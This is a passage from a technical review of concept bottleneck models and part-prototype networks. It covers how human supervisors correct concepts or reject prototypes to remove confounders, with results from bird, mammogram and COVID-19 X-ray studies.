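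Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-level labels agree with the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. For example, a hidden leg is still labelled grey if the species usually has grey legs. A model can therefore reach 97% concept accuracy only by inferring some concepts from the species, when it is meant to predict the species from the concepts.

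Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels alone. The best identified the species 37.5% of the time, far below what CBMs achieve. A CBM could exceed 37.5% using only the labeled concepts, because the labels contain mistakes and a photograph can show finer differences than "present" or "absent". Still, accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that a CBM bases its predictions on the concepts it displays.

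### Birds on shifted backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck makes a model less dependent on a confounder. They created TravelingBirds by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training images, each species had its own type of scene, such as a forest path. In the test images, they shuffled the pairs, so a species shown on forest paths in training might appear in a coffee shop. This test is harsher than Waterbirds because no training image breaks the pattern.

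The table compares these results with those on ordinary CUB photographs. The researchers trained separate models for each column.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Shuffled scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Joint CBM | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Sequential CBM | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Independent CBM | 76.0% | 51.8% |

The CBMs did much better than the ordinary network when the scenes changed, even without a supervisor correcting them. Koh and colleagues attribute this to many species sharing each concept. In the training images, birds with black wings appear against many types of scene, so a scene predicts black wings less well than it predicts a species.

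The protection is partial, since the CBMs still misclassified about half of the birds. Their concept error roughly doubled, to about 7%, or eight wrong concepts per bird instead of four. The species-level labels probably contributed. All birds of a species have the same 112 labels and the same type of scene, so a concept predictor could get every concept right during training from the scene alone.

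Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment and warned that an arbitrary set of concepts might not help. If a concept is as closely tied to the background as the class is, the bottleneck offers no advantage. Their test is still in use, for instance in *AIM* (2025), which proposes a self-supervised masking method.

CBMs can also depend on backgrounds when the training photographs haven't been manipulated. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, trained CBMs on ordinary CUB photographs and changed the backgrounds only for testing. The accuracy of a standard CBM fell from 74.2% to 59.0% with random scenes and to 59.1% with plain black. Since plain black lowered accuracy as much as misleading scenes did, the drop may have come from removing the usual background or from the unnatural appearance of the cut-out birds. The experiment can't separate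 these explanations.

### What a supervisor can see and change

In a concept bottleneck model, a supervisor sees a list of named concepts with a value and a weight for each. Knab and colleagues note that this helps locate a fault. If "webbed feet" has the wrong value, the fault is in the concept predictor. If all the values are right but the class is wrong, the fault is in the label predictor. Changing a weight in the label predictor affects every image.

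The list of concepts is fixed before training, which limits what the supervisor can reject. Someone choosing concepts to identify gulls is unlikely to include "water", so the hypothetical CBM has no unit for it. If water influences the value for "webbed feet", deleting "webbed feet" would remove the shortcut but also a genuine property of gulls. The supervisor would have to correct the concept predictor instead, which is as opaque as an ordinary network.

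ProtoPNet has no such list, so an unanticipated confounder can become its own prototype. The supervisor can find it by looking through the prototypes and delete it without losing anything that defines a gull. However, a patch has no name. One that shows a beak against the sea could stand for the beak, the water or the edge between them, and a red patch on a wing could stand for its colour or its texture. This is the same ambiguity as with the sports car, although seeing several images that activate the prototype can help to resolve it. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* similarly criticises part-prototype networks because they "lack high-level, controllable semantics".

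Because prototypes have no names, it is also harder to correct a single prediction. A person can say whether a bird has webbed feet, but there is no obvious right value for its similarity to a particular patch. People who supervise part-prototype networks therefore usually judge the prototype itself.

The two designs require human work at different times. For a CBM, people have to choose the concepts and supply concept labels before training. ProtoPNet needs no concept labels, but checking the whole CUB model means interpreting 2,000 patches after training, compared with 112 named concepts in the CBM. Several prototypes can also show the same confounder, because each class has its own prototypes and no term in the loss directly prevents duplicates.

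Koh and colleagues tested whether they could avoid a special architecture by finding the concepts inside an ordinary network. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict each bird concept from the network's internal features. The probes had an error of about 9%, compared with 3% for the CBMs. Even an accurate probe would only have shown that the network contained information about a concept such as webbed feet, without letting the supervisor change that concept alone and see the effect on the prediction.

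## Correcting concept values one image at a time, 2020 to 2026

In an intervention on a concept bottleneck model, a supervisor corrects a wrong concept value for one image, and the label predictor recomputes the class. The correction does not change the model, so it does not carry over to the next image.

The invented example of the gull in the car park shows how much it matters which concept is corrected. The table uses the same weights as before and compares correcting "webbed feet" with correcting each of the other values.

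| Corrected concept | Predicted value | Right value | Score for "gull" | Probability of "gull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Hooked beak | 0.9 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Grey wings | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Green neck | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| All four | | | 3.5 | 0.97 |

Correcting the feet or the neck changes the prediction from "pigeon" to "gull", while correcting the beak or the wings takes the supervisor just as long but leaves the prediction wrong.

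### Corrections from stored labels

Koh and colleagues tested interventions without a human supervisor, using a program that replaced predicted concept values with the correct ones from the dataset's labels. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The program always corrected concepts in the same order, starting with the one that had helped most on held-out images.

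Most of these stored values came from a single radiologist, and similar networks match the consensus grade about as well as one radiologist does. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist and a CBM together could outperform either alone, but said that only careful human studies could show this.

For birds, the program corrected related concepts together, since one answer about wing colour determines the values of "black wings", "red wings" and so on. The 112 concepts form 28 such groups. The program chose groups at random, and accuracy rose substantially only after it had corrected several of them.

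Interventions helped most after independent training, in which the label predictor learns from correct concept values like those a supervisor enters. But in one joint model for X-rays, which gave the concept labels very little weight during training, entering correct values slightly increased the error because the units no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

The bird results are probably too optimistic. All photographs of a species share the same stored concept values, so each correction reveals a fact about the species, and enough corrections identify it. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB, the bird dataset, but only to about 29% on SkinCon, a collection of skin images.

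They also trained CBMs on the crowdworkers' labels for individual bird photographs. Correcting concepts then increased the error, both in random order and when starting with the most uncertain concepts. This is a serious problem for the claim that interventions work on CUB, although these labels are noisy and some of the corrections were wrong.

Another problem is that researchers commonly set a concept to zero if the photograph does not show the relevant part. When Shin and colleagues did this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error grew to more than seven times its original level. A black tern still has black wings when they are hidden, but a zero in the label predictor's input means that it doesn't, so a supervisor who cannot see the wings should leave the value alone.

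### Choosing which concept to ask about

A supervisor rarely has time to check all 112 concepts for each image. Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing which concept to check next. In the formulas, ĉ is a concept's predicted value and c is its correct value.

- **Random:** pick any concept.
- **Uncertainty:** pick the concept with ĉ closest to 0.5.
- **Concept error:** pick the concept with the largest |ĉ − c|. This requires the right answer, so it serves only as a yardstick.
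- **Contribution:** pick the concept with the largest Σⱼ |ĉ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉ|, where fⱼ is the score for class j.
- **Expected change:** pick the concept with the largest (1 − ĉ) D(y₀ ‖ y) + ĉ D(y₁ ‖ y). Here y stands for the current class probabilities, y₀ and y₁ for the probabilities with the concept set to 0 or 1, and D for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
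- **Expected certainty:** pick the concept whose value should, on average, do most to concentrate the probability on few classes.

For the gull, the uncertainty rule ties the wings and the neck for first, since both values are 0.3 from 0.5. The expected-change rule puts the neck first, with 0.143 against 0.066 for the feet, 0.027 for the beak and 0.017 for the wings. The feet are the worst mistake, but neither rule puts them first because the model predicts with high confidence that the bird has no webbed feet. This matters for debugging because a shortcut can cause confident errors.

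On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections per image in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. When the program corrected whole groups of concepts, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. On SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, but it reduced the number of corrections by less than the uncertainty rule did on CUB, and corrections increased the error under every rule in models with sequential or joint training.

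These rules take little computing time compared with the roughly 0.7 seconds a person needs per concept. For 112 concepts, the expected-change rule runs the label predictor 226 times, which takes less than a hundredth of a second on the researchers' hardware.

Some questions cost more than others. Almost anyone can see a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, but other findings require a radiologist. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, included this price in their rule, which picks the concept with the highest

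α × uncertainty + β × effect on the label − γ × price

The effect is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class. The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ on held-out images. For chest X-rays, they consulted experts and gave easy, moderate and difficult concepts difficulty scores of 1, 3 and 10. Taking these scores into account gave better accuracy for the same total score.

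When all questions cost the same, Chauhan and colleagues report that asking five of them gives a gain of 5 to 10% over competing methods in their abstract, but 20 to 25% over fixed question orders in their results section. Both comparisons show a gain, but its size is less clear.

One of their examples suggests that real supervisors would save less. For a bird in shadow with closed wings, a fixed order selected the beak's shape and the wings' colour, which the model could largely predict from the image. The new rule looks for concepts that are hard for the model, and it selected the colour under the tail and the shape of the wings. Such concepts can easily be hard for people too. The stored labels contain the answers, but a person looking at the same photograph may not be able to give them.

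### Supervisors who are unsure

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. Participants gave 4,984 answers covering all 28 groups of concepts, and could spread each answer over several options, for example 70% "dagger-shaped beak" and 30% "pointed beak". Compared with the species-level labels, people tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, often at exactly 0 or 100%.

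A CBM can accept such answers directly. If the supervisor is 70% sure that the gull has webbed feet and enters 0.7 instead of 1, the probability of "gull" rises to 0.80 instead of 0.91. But Collins and colleagues found that models handled people's uncertain answers poorly. Some answers corrected the predicted species, but others made a correct prediction wrong, even when the program used the true species to choose the most helpful questions.

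Training on uncertain concept labels reduced the damage but did not remove it. In an experiment with simulated uncertainty, too much uncertainty during training made the model worse. CUB's original annotators could mark an answer as "probably" right, and accuracy after interventions also depended heavily on the probability that Collins and colleagues assigned to that word.

All this weakens the usual assumption that a human's answer should override the model's. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models: Learning to Defer Interventions to Inaccurate Experts* (2025) proposes that the model learn when to ask a person.

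### Training a model to use corrections

Ordinary training never exposes a CBM to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning to Receive Help* that this is why interventions work unevenly, and they simulated corrections during training. Their model, IntCEM, represents each concept with two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". If the predicted probability of the concept is p, the label predictor receives p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻. An intervention sets p to 0 or 1.

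For each training image, the program first reveals the right values of about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random. A small network then chooses up to six more to reveal, one at a time. This network learns to imitate a rule that knows the right class and always picks the most helpful concept. The part of the loss that concerns the class is

[loss before + γᵀ × loss after] / (1 + γᵀ)

where "before" and "after" refer to the additional corrections, T is their number, and γ is 1.1. A mistake after six corrections therefore counts 1.77 times as much as one before them, so the model has a reason to make good use of help.

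Without corrections, the versions of IntCEM correctly identified 76.2% to 78.0% of CUB birds, compared with 79.0% for the same design trained with the earlier method. With corrections, IntCEM was more accurate than the earlier model on all five tasks. After many corrections, IntCEM with random questions was more accurate than the earlier model with questions chosen by the rule that uses the correct class. The small network chose questions up to twice as fast as the rule of Chauhan and colleagues.

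The same openness makes the model vulnerable to wrong corrections, including malicious ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) similarly reports that, in other designs, models that gained more from correct values also lost more from wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in IntCEM than in ordinary CBMs. A correction may therefore help partly because it gives the label predictor information beyond the concept's stated meaning. This helps accuracy but makes it harder for a supervisor to know what a correction did.

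### Interventions by real people

Even recent medical studies often take their corrections from stored labels. In *NeRD* (2026), a model that writes out its reasoning about skin lesions needed an average of 2.26 corrections per case across 73 cases, and overall accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. The program intervened only on cases the model had misclassified, which a clinician would not know in advance. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) used the same kind of advance knowledge on cancer images. Correcting all wrong concepts raised the AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses.

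In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnose ten skin images using a CBM whose concept values they could correct. The CBM was right on 70% of the images. Seven participants intervened, making 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. About half of the changes looked like corrections of errors. In the rest, participants chose intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly, which suggests they were unsure or exploring how the model worked.

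In a second study, 104 people played the card game Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Only 23 of the 52 who could intervene did so. Furby and colleagues found that people's decisions agreed more with the models' when they had concept explanations, but accuracy did not rise significantly. They also found that interventions often increased trust, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. The expert study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

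Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They analysed the answers of 705 people, who either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones or told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to see the model's answer, to see its six concept values as well, or to be able to change those values.

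For emails, people working alone were 76% accurate, those who saw only the model's answer were 81% accurate, and those who saw the concepts were 83% accurate, whether or not they could change them. The three groups with help did not differ significantly. Concepts did help people notice mistakes, because on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. People who could change concepts mainly changed wrong ones, as intended.

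Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues concluded that interventions improve on the model's own answer only if people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and use the controls. The last condition calls for caution because part of the analysis leaves out people who never changed a concept, and those who remain may simply have been more careful. The studies also used six concepts, while the usual CUB models have 112.

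### Reusing past corrections

The main objection to interventions is that they don't fix the model. At 0.7 seconds per concept, making 12 corrections to each of CUB's 5,794 test photographs would take about 13.5 hours, and correcting another 5,794 would take just as long. Koh and colleagues had already asked how a model might learn from interventions to avoid similar mistakes.

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, proposed adding a memory to concept bottleneck models. When a supervisor corrects an image, the program stores the correction together with the image's features, taken from just before the concept predictor's last layer. For each new image, it finds the stored image with the most similar features. If the distance between the two sets of features is below a threshold, it applies the stored image's correction to the new one.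 The researchers set the threshold as high as they could without lowering accuracy on the training images.

They compared this memory with fine-tuning, which here means training the CBM further on the images the corrections came from. All the corrections were simulated. In both digit tasks, the concepts are the digits, and the model classifies each digit as odd or even.

| Test images | Unchanged CBM | CBM with memory | CBM after fine-tuning |
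|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with blur, noise and similar changes | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, one of them rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, with colour as a confounder | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory helped in every test, and it did better than fine-tuning when the problem was a rare digit. The bird test was easy in one respect, because the stored corrections came from unaltered versions of the same photographs.

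The last row matters most for debugging, and there the memory achieved only about a third of fine-tuning's improvement. Where it found a similar stored mistake, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 85.9%, so the corrections worked well. But the overall gain implies that it found one for only about a tenth of the images. This may be because the program measures similarity using the faulty model's own features. If these mostly describe colour, two images of the same digit in different colours may get a low similarity score.

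The confounder also makes corrections hard to obtain. While colour still predicts the digit, the model classifies the digits correctly and a supervisor has nothing to correct. Steinmann and colleagues therefore assumed access to some corrections on images without the confounder.

A memory has practical advantages over fine-tuning. Adding a correction requires no training, and a supervisor can inspect the stored corrections and delete a bad one. The memory can also flag images that resemble past mistakes for a person to check. On the coloured digits, it ranked a random mistake above a random correct prediction 83.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a method based on the model's confidence. On ordinary CUB photographs, the two methods performed about equally well.

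However, reusing corrections can only repair wrong concept values. When a model misclassifies a landbird because its final layer counts water as evidence for a waterbird, no concept value is wrong. The supervisor could get the right class by marking water as absent, but the memory would then store that false value and reuse it on later images.

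## From masks to judgements on whole prototypes, 2021 to 2023

Correcting a concept value fixes one prediction. In a part-prototype network, a supervisor can correct the prototype that responds to a confounder, and retraining then changes how the model treats every image. Researchers first made these corrections by drawing masks, and later by asking people to accept or reject whole prototypes.

### Masks for prototypes in mammograms

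Radiologists judge a lump in a mammogram partly by its margin, or border. A circumscribed margin is sharp, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin spikes pointing outwards, which are a sign of cancer. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to tell these types apart. It was accurate on held-out images, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. ProtoPNet's loss allows this, because a prototype can come from any part of any training image of its class.

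Cropping the images tightly around the lump would remove most of the healthy tissue, but it can also remove information about the lump's margin. In preliminary work on another dataset, the AUROC for recognising spiculated margins was 0.80 when the images included some surrounding tissue and 0.64 when they did not.

Barnett and colleagues used masks instead. A radiologist marked the margin on 30 images, circling the most prominent features and tracing the rest with a line. The other images had only a rectangle that a radiologist had drawn around the lump. The researchers turned both kinds of drawing into masks and added a penalty, the fine-annotation loss, to ProtoPNet's training:

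cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep + λ₃ Fine

Fine = Σᵢ [ Σ(p in class yᵢ) ‖mᵢ ⊙ Aₚ(xᵢ)‖ + Σ(p not in class yᵢ) ‖Sₚ(xᵢ)‖ ]

Here Sₚ(xᵢ) is the grid of similarities between prototype p and the parts of image i, and Aₚ(xᵢ) is that grid enlarged to the size of the image. The mask mᵢ is 0 at relevant pixels and 1 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The penalty grows when a prototype of the right class activates outside the marked area, or when a prototype of another class activates anywhere in the image.

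An invented image of a spiculated lump has four regions. The first two show the spikes, so the mask is (0, 0, 1, 1). A spiculated prototype with similarities (2, 0, 3, 4) contributes √(3² + 4²) = 5, because the mask removes its similarity of 2 at the spikes. The mask is not applied to a circumscribed prototype, so one with similarities (2, 1, 2, 0) contributes √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, which brings the total to 8.

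Each training batch combined 75 images that had rectangles with 10 that had detailed masks, so some of the 30 detailed masks influenced every update. Ross and colleagues had found, using their gradient penalty, that a few masks help much more when every batch includes some. The researchers also replaced max-pooling with the average of the nine highest of the 196 similarities, because a lump's margin runs all the way around it.

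The data came from 484 patients of one American hospital system. The researchers excluded two margin types, one rare and one uninformative, which left 516 images, and kept 78 of these for testing. Besides AUROC, they measured activation precision, the share of a prototype's most activated 5% of pixels that lie inside the area a radiologist marked. For an ordinary network, they computed activation precision from Grad-CAM maps.

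| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation precision, whole lump | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Activation precision, marked margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Nearly all of IAIA-BL's strongest activations fell inside the lump, compared with about half for the other models. Fewer than half of IAIA-BL's fell on the marked margin, so a typical prototype still covered more than the feature it represented. In *FPN-IAIA-BL*, Yang criticises earlier prototype models for using large parts of an image when only a small part is relevant, and proposes prototypes at several scales.

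The masks probably did not make the model more accurate on these images. In the tuning experiments, models trained without the penalty were among those with the highest AUROC, and doubling the penalty's weight from the chosen 0.001 to 0.002 lowered AUROC. The lead over ProtoPNet more likely comes from the new pooling, and with 78 test images it could also be chance. But the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so the test could not show whether the masks would help on images from other hospitals. In *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models for Breast Cancer Prediction*, Kim, Barnett and colleagues (2026) re-examined the effects of the penalty and the pooling, and extended the model from three margin types to all five that radiologists use.

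IAIA-BL predicts whether a lump is malignant from the three margin scores alone. Barnett and colleagues trained this last step separately so that the malignancy labels could not change what the margin scores meant, much as in a sequential CBM. The AUROC for malignancy was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists. But a doctor can see some of the model's mistakes. In one case it classified a spiculated lump as circumscribed, and the maps showed that it had matched only the smooth part of the border.

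The researchers also pruned the model, which started with five prototypes for each margin type. They deleted four of the fifteen because they were duplicates, and this hardly changed the AUROC. They did not use these judgements to retrain the model, so all the corrective feedback came from the masks. The method needed only 30 detailed masks, but it also needed a rectangle on each of the remaining training images.

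### Rejecting prototypes that show no bird

A mask limits where prototypes may activate on one image, but it does not identify the prototype at fault. Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, let the user reject the prototype itself. The program keeps a copy of the rejected vector as an "antitype", and retraining adds a penalty for prototypes that lie close to one:

Refine = max log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) / (−log ε)

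where d² is the squared distance between a prototype and an antitype. This is ProtoPNet's similarity score, rescaled so that it equals 1 when the two vectors coincide. Another term keeps the prototypes within the range of values that image features can take, so that they do not drift to places where no image part could match them.

Each round starts with projection, which gives every prototype a picture. The user rejects the bad prototypes, and the network trains with all the antitypes collected so far. This works even if the backbone stays fixed, and fixing it makes each round faster.

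The researchers tested the method on all 200 CUB species with 2,000 prototypes. A program took the place of the user and rejected every prototype whose patch lay entirely outside the bird's outline in the dataset. Initially, between 157 and 251 prototypes failed this test, depending on the run. After one round of revision, all the rejected prototypes had moved to different patches, but some had moved to other pieces of background, and 38 to 77 prototypes failed. The number reached zero after five rounds.

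The program made about 350 rejections in total, which Gerstenberger and colleagues count as 350 clicks and compare with masking some 6,200 training images by hand. This comparison understates the effort the method requires, because a person would also have to look through 2,000 prototypes in each round to find the ones to reject.

Simply deleting the background prototypes was better for accuracy:

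| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any correction | 77.8% |
| Background prototypes deleted, final layer retrained | 77.6% |
| Background prototypes revised over five rounds, final layer retrained | 74.9% |

However, these were ordinary CUB photographs, and a model that stops using the background should lose some accuracy on them, so we can't tell from the table which method is better. In the revised model, the number of prototypes that overlapped the bird by at least 75% also rose from 1,077 to 1,583. Deletion cannot raise this number, because it leaves the remaining prototypes unchanged, including those that show mostly water and the edge of a wing.

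### The ProtoPDebug loop

Deleting prototypes did little harm in that test, where about nine in ten overlapped the bird. It can fail when a confounder is stronger. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with two prototypes per class on photographs marked with coloured squares, and in one class both prototypes learned the square. Deleting them would have left the network with no prototypes for recognising that class. They then added a loss term that pushes prototypes of the same class apart. One prototype still learned the square, and the other learned nothing useful, because the square alone was enough to classify the training images.

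Their own method, ProtoPDebug, keeps all the prototypes and retrains them while forbidding particular content. A session works as follows:

1. For each prototype, find the training images that activate it most (five for birds, ten for X-rays) and highlight where it activates.
2. Show these images to the supervisor, who can mark a highlighted area as a confounder, mark it as worth keeping, or move on.
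3. Cut out each marked area as the box that holds 95% of the prototype's activation, or as several boxes if the activation falls in separate places. Run the cut-out through the backbone, and add the result to a set of forbidden concepts, F, or a set of valid concepts, V.
4. If the supervisor found no confounders, stop. Otherwise, retrain the network with penalties based on F and V and return to step 1.

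The supervisor can forbid a concept for one class or for all of them. For example, snow should not help to tell a dog from a wolf, but a class called "winter" may need it. An artefact such as a text mark on an X-ray is never a valid reason for a prediction, so the supervisor can forbid it for every class.

The program that Bontempelli and colleagues published requires more manual work than the description suggests. The supervisor types one letter for each patch (y to forbid it, n to skip it, r to remember it), and then someone has to crop the chosen patches by hand and save them in the right folder. Each training run took 5 to 30 minutes on the researchers' hardware, so the supervisor has to wait between rounds.

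### The forgetting and remembering losses

Ideally, debugging would find the network closest to the old one that no longer responds to the forbidden concepts. Bontempelli and colleagues approximate this by continuing to train the old network on a new loss:

ProtoPNet loss + λ₁ Forget + λ₂ Remember

Forget = (1/K) Σ(classes y) max(p in class y, f in F_y) act(p, f)

Remember = −(1/K) Σ(classes y) min(p in class y, g in V_y) act(p, g)

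K is the number of classes, and F_y and V_y are the forbidden and valid concepts for class y. The activation, act, is ProtoPNet's usual similarity score, computed here between a prototype and a cut-out. In the forgetting loss, ε is 10⁻⁸.

In the invented network that tells gulls from pigeons, the class "gull" has prototypes for a beak, a wing and water. Suppose the supervisor forbids a cut-out of water for gulls:

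| Gull prototype | d² to the water cut-out | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.50 | log(2.50/1.50) = 0.51 |
| Wing | 1.20 | log(2.20/1.20) = 0.61 |
| Water | 0.02 | log(1.02/0.02) = 3.93 |

The maximum for gulls is 3.93. Pigeons have no forbidden concepts and contribute 0, so the forgetting loss is (3.93 + 0)/2 = 1.97. The bird experiments used λ₁ = 100, which would add 197 to the total, far more than the other terms. If training moves the water prototype to a squared distance of 1, its activation falls to log 2 = 0.69 and the forgetting loss to 0.35.

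If the supervisor forbids water for every class, the loss also includes pigeon prototypes. The nearest one is at a squared distance of 0.50, so its activation is log(1.50/0.50) = 1.10, and the loss before retraining is (3.93 + 1.10)/2 = 2.52.

The penalty is strongest when a prototype closely resembles the cut-out. Moving the prototype slightly further away lowers its activation about 14 times as fast at a squared distance of 0.02 as at 1. The loss takes the maximum over all prototypes of a class, so it still applies after the first prototype has moved away. If the wing prototype later drifted towards water, it would become the new maximum and be penalised, whereas deleting the water prototype would not protect against this drift.

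The remembering loss rewards prototypes for activating on cut-outs that the supervisor approved. It is meant for data in which confounders are so common that good prototypes rarely emerge or survive without help. The loss takes a minimum over every pair of prototype and approved cut-out, so it also pulls a wing prototype towards an approved beak, which could make prototypes more alike. Bontempelli and colleagues did not use it for birds. For X-rays, they used it late in the session with a weight of 0.01, compared with 200 for the forgetting loss.

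### Three corrections against a mask on every image

In the first experiment, the researchers planted confounders in the training photographs of three out of five CUB species. They added a coloured square to every photograph, using a different colour for each species. The squares had a fixed size and a random position. The test photographs had no squares. ProtoPDebug received three corrections, one cut-out for each colour. For comparison, the researchers trained IAIA-BL with masks on three, 5%, 20% or all of the training images. Every method had its feedback from the start, so nobody inspected any prototypes.

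All the models reached nearly perfect F1 scores on the training images. On the test images, the ordinary ProtoPNet did much worse than one trained on photographs without squares, while ProtoPDebug matched that clean model. IAIA-BL improved with more masks but did not match the clean model even with a mask on every image.

The reason is not obvious, since a mask on every image covers every square. The weight of IAIA-BL's penalty, 0.001, may have been too low for such a strong confounder. But the researchers also tried higher weights, with inconsistent results, and chose 0.001 because it gave the best F1 on the test images. Choosing the weight on the test images favoured IAIA-BL, if anything.

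Coloured squares suit concept-level feedback unusually well. All squares of one colour look the same, so a single cut-out represents them all, whereas water can be blue, grey or full of reflections. The researchers also knew in advance what to forbid. Even in this setting, ProtoPDebug occasionally learned a prototype of water, a natural confounder they had not forbidden.

### Laypeople judging branches, sky and sea

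For the second experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species whose natural backgrounds already misled the network. They trained one ProtoPNet on birds without backgrounds and another on whole photographs, then tested both on images with backgrounds swapped between species. They kept the 20 species with the largest gap in F1 between the two networks, repeated the comparison on those, and debugged the five most affected.

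For each round, the researchers recruited ten new laypeople online as supervisors. They saw a bird photograph with a highlighted patch and decided whether the patch covered part of the bird or only (or almost only) background. A patch counted as a confounder if at least eight of the ten chose background. An answer took 6 seconds on average, and participants agreed 96% of the time.

| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | No agreement |
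|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

In the first round, two species had prototypes of branches and a third had one of sky. Retraining removed most of these, but a prototype of the black-footed albatross now showed the sea. After the second retraining, the participants accepted every prototype. Three background patches could remain in the last round because acceptance required only that the image that most strongly activated a prototype showed no confounder.

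The high agreement is good evidence that people can give this feedback without training, though it was partly due to the set-up. The researchers removed patches smaller than 200 pixels, which people might have overlooked, and paid a bonus to participants who agreed with the others. The question was also easy because nobody had to know what distinguishes one species from another. However, a patch with half a wing and a lot of sea counts as "bird" under these instructions, so a prototype that mixes the two can pass.

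The corrections raised F1 for all five species:

| Species | ProtoPNet | ProtoPDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Activation precision, measured here against the outline of the bird, rose from about 0.7 to 0.90 on average, but predictions did not always improve. For both prototypes of the seaside sparrow, activation precision rose from 0.79 to 0.95, but F1 for that species hardly changed. Perhaps the network located the sparrow without detecting the features that distinguish it from similar birds.

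Two species account for about four fifths of the total gain. The researchers also chose these five species because the background affected them most, to show how much debugging could achieve. The mean gain of 0.13 therefore does not indicate how much an average species would gain. They gave no results for the other 15 species in the model, which could have shown whether correcting some classes harms others.

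### COVID-19 X-rays

For their third experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues used the data on which DeGrave and colleagues had found networks using laterality markers. They simplified the task to telling COVID-19 from no disease. They trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images and tested on 597 positive and 1,147 negative images from other sources.

Because laypeople had agreed so closely about birds, the researchers judged the X-rays in their own lab instead of recruiting participants. Agreement about where a bird is gives only weak evidence that people would agree about X-rays. The researchers limited themselves to obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body or on the arms and elbows. As they point out, a medical expert could also have said which parts of the lungs the model should use.

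After three rounds of correction, F1 had risen from 0.26 to 0.54. The original network diagnosed COVID-19 far too often, and the corrected one made more balanced errors. If F1 is the average over the two classes, as in the first experiment, a program that always answered "COVID-19" would score 0.26 on the test images, and one that always answered "healthy" would score 0.40. The original network was therefore about as good as a program that ignores the image. The corrected network was clearly better, but still far from good enough for use in a hospital.

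With the remembering loss, F1 was 0.55 after the second correction and 0.54 after the third, compared with 0.44 and 0.40 without it. The forgetting loss alone only steers the network away from forbidden concepts, and most of an X-ray is neither a forbidden concept nor a sign of COVID-19. The last round of corrections did not improve F1 in either case, although the supervisors still had confounders to remove.

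### Scale, recurring confounders and mistaken supervisors

Participants in the human study had only ten prototypes to accept or reject, two for each of five bird species, whereas the full CUB model of Chen and colleagues has 2,000. Gerstenberger and colleagues revised a model of that size, but with a simulated user, which never got tired or made a mistake, so neither group tested real people on a full-size model.

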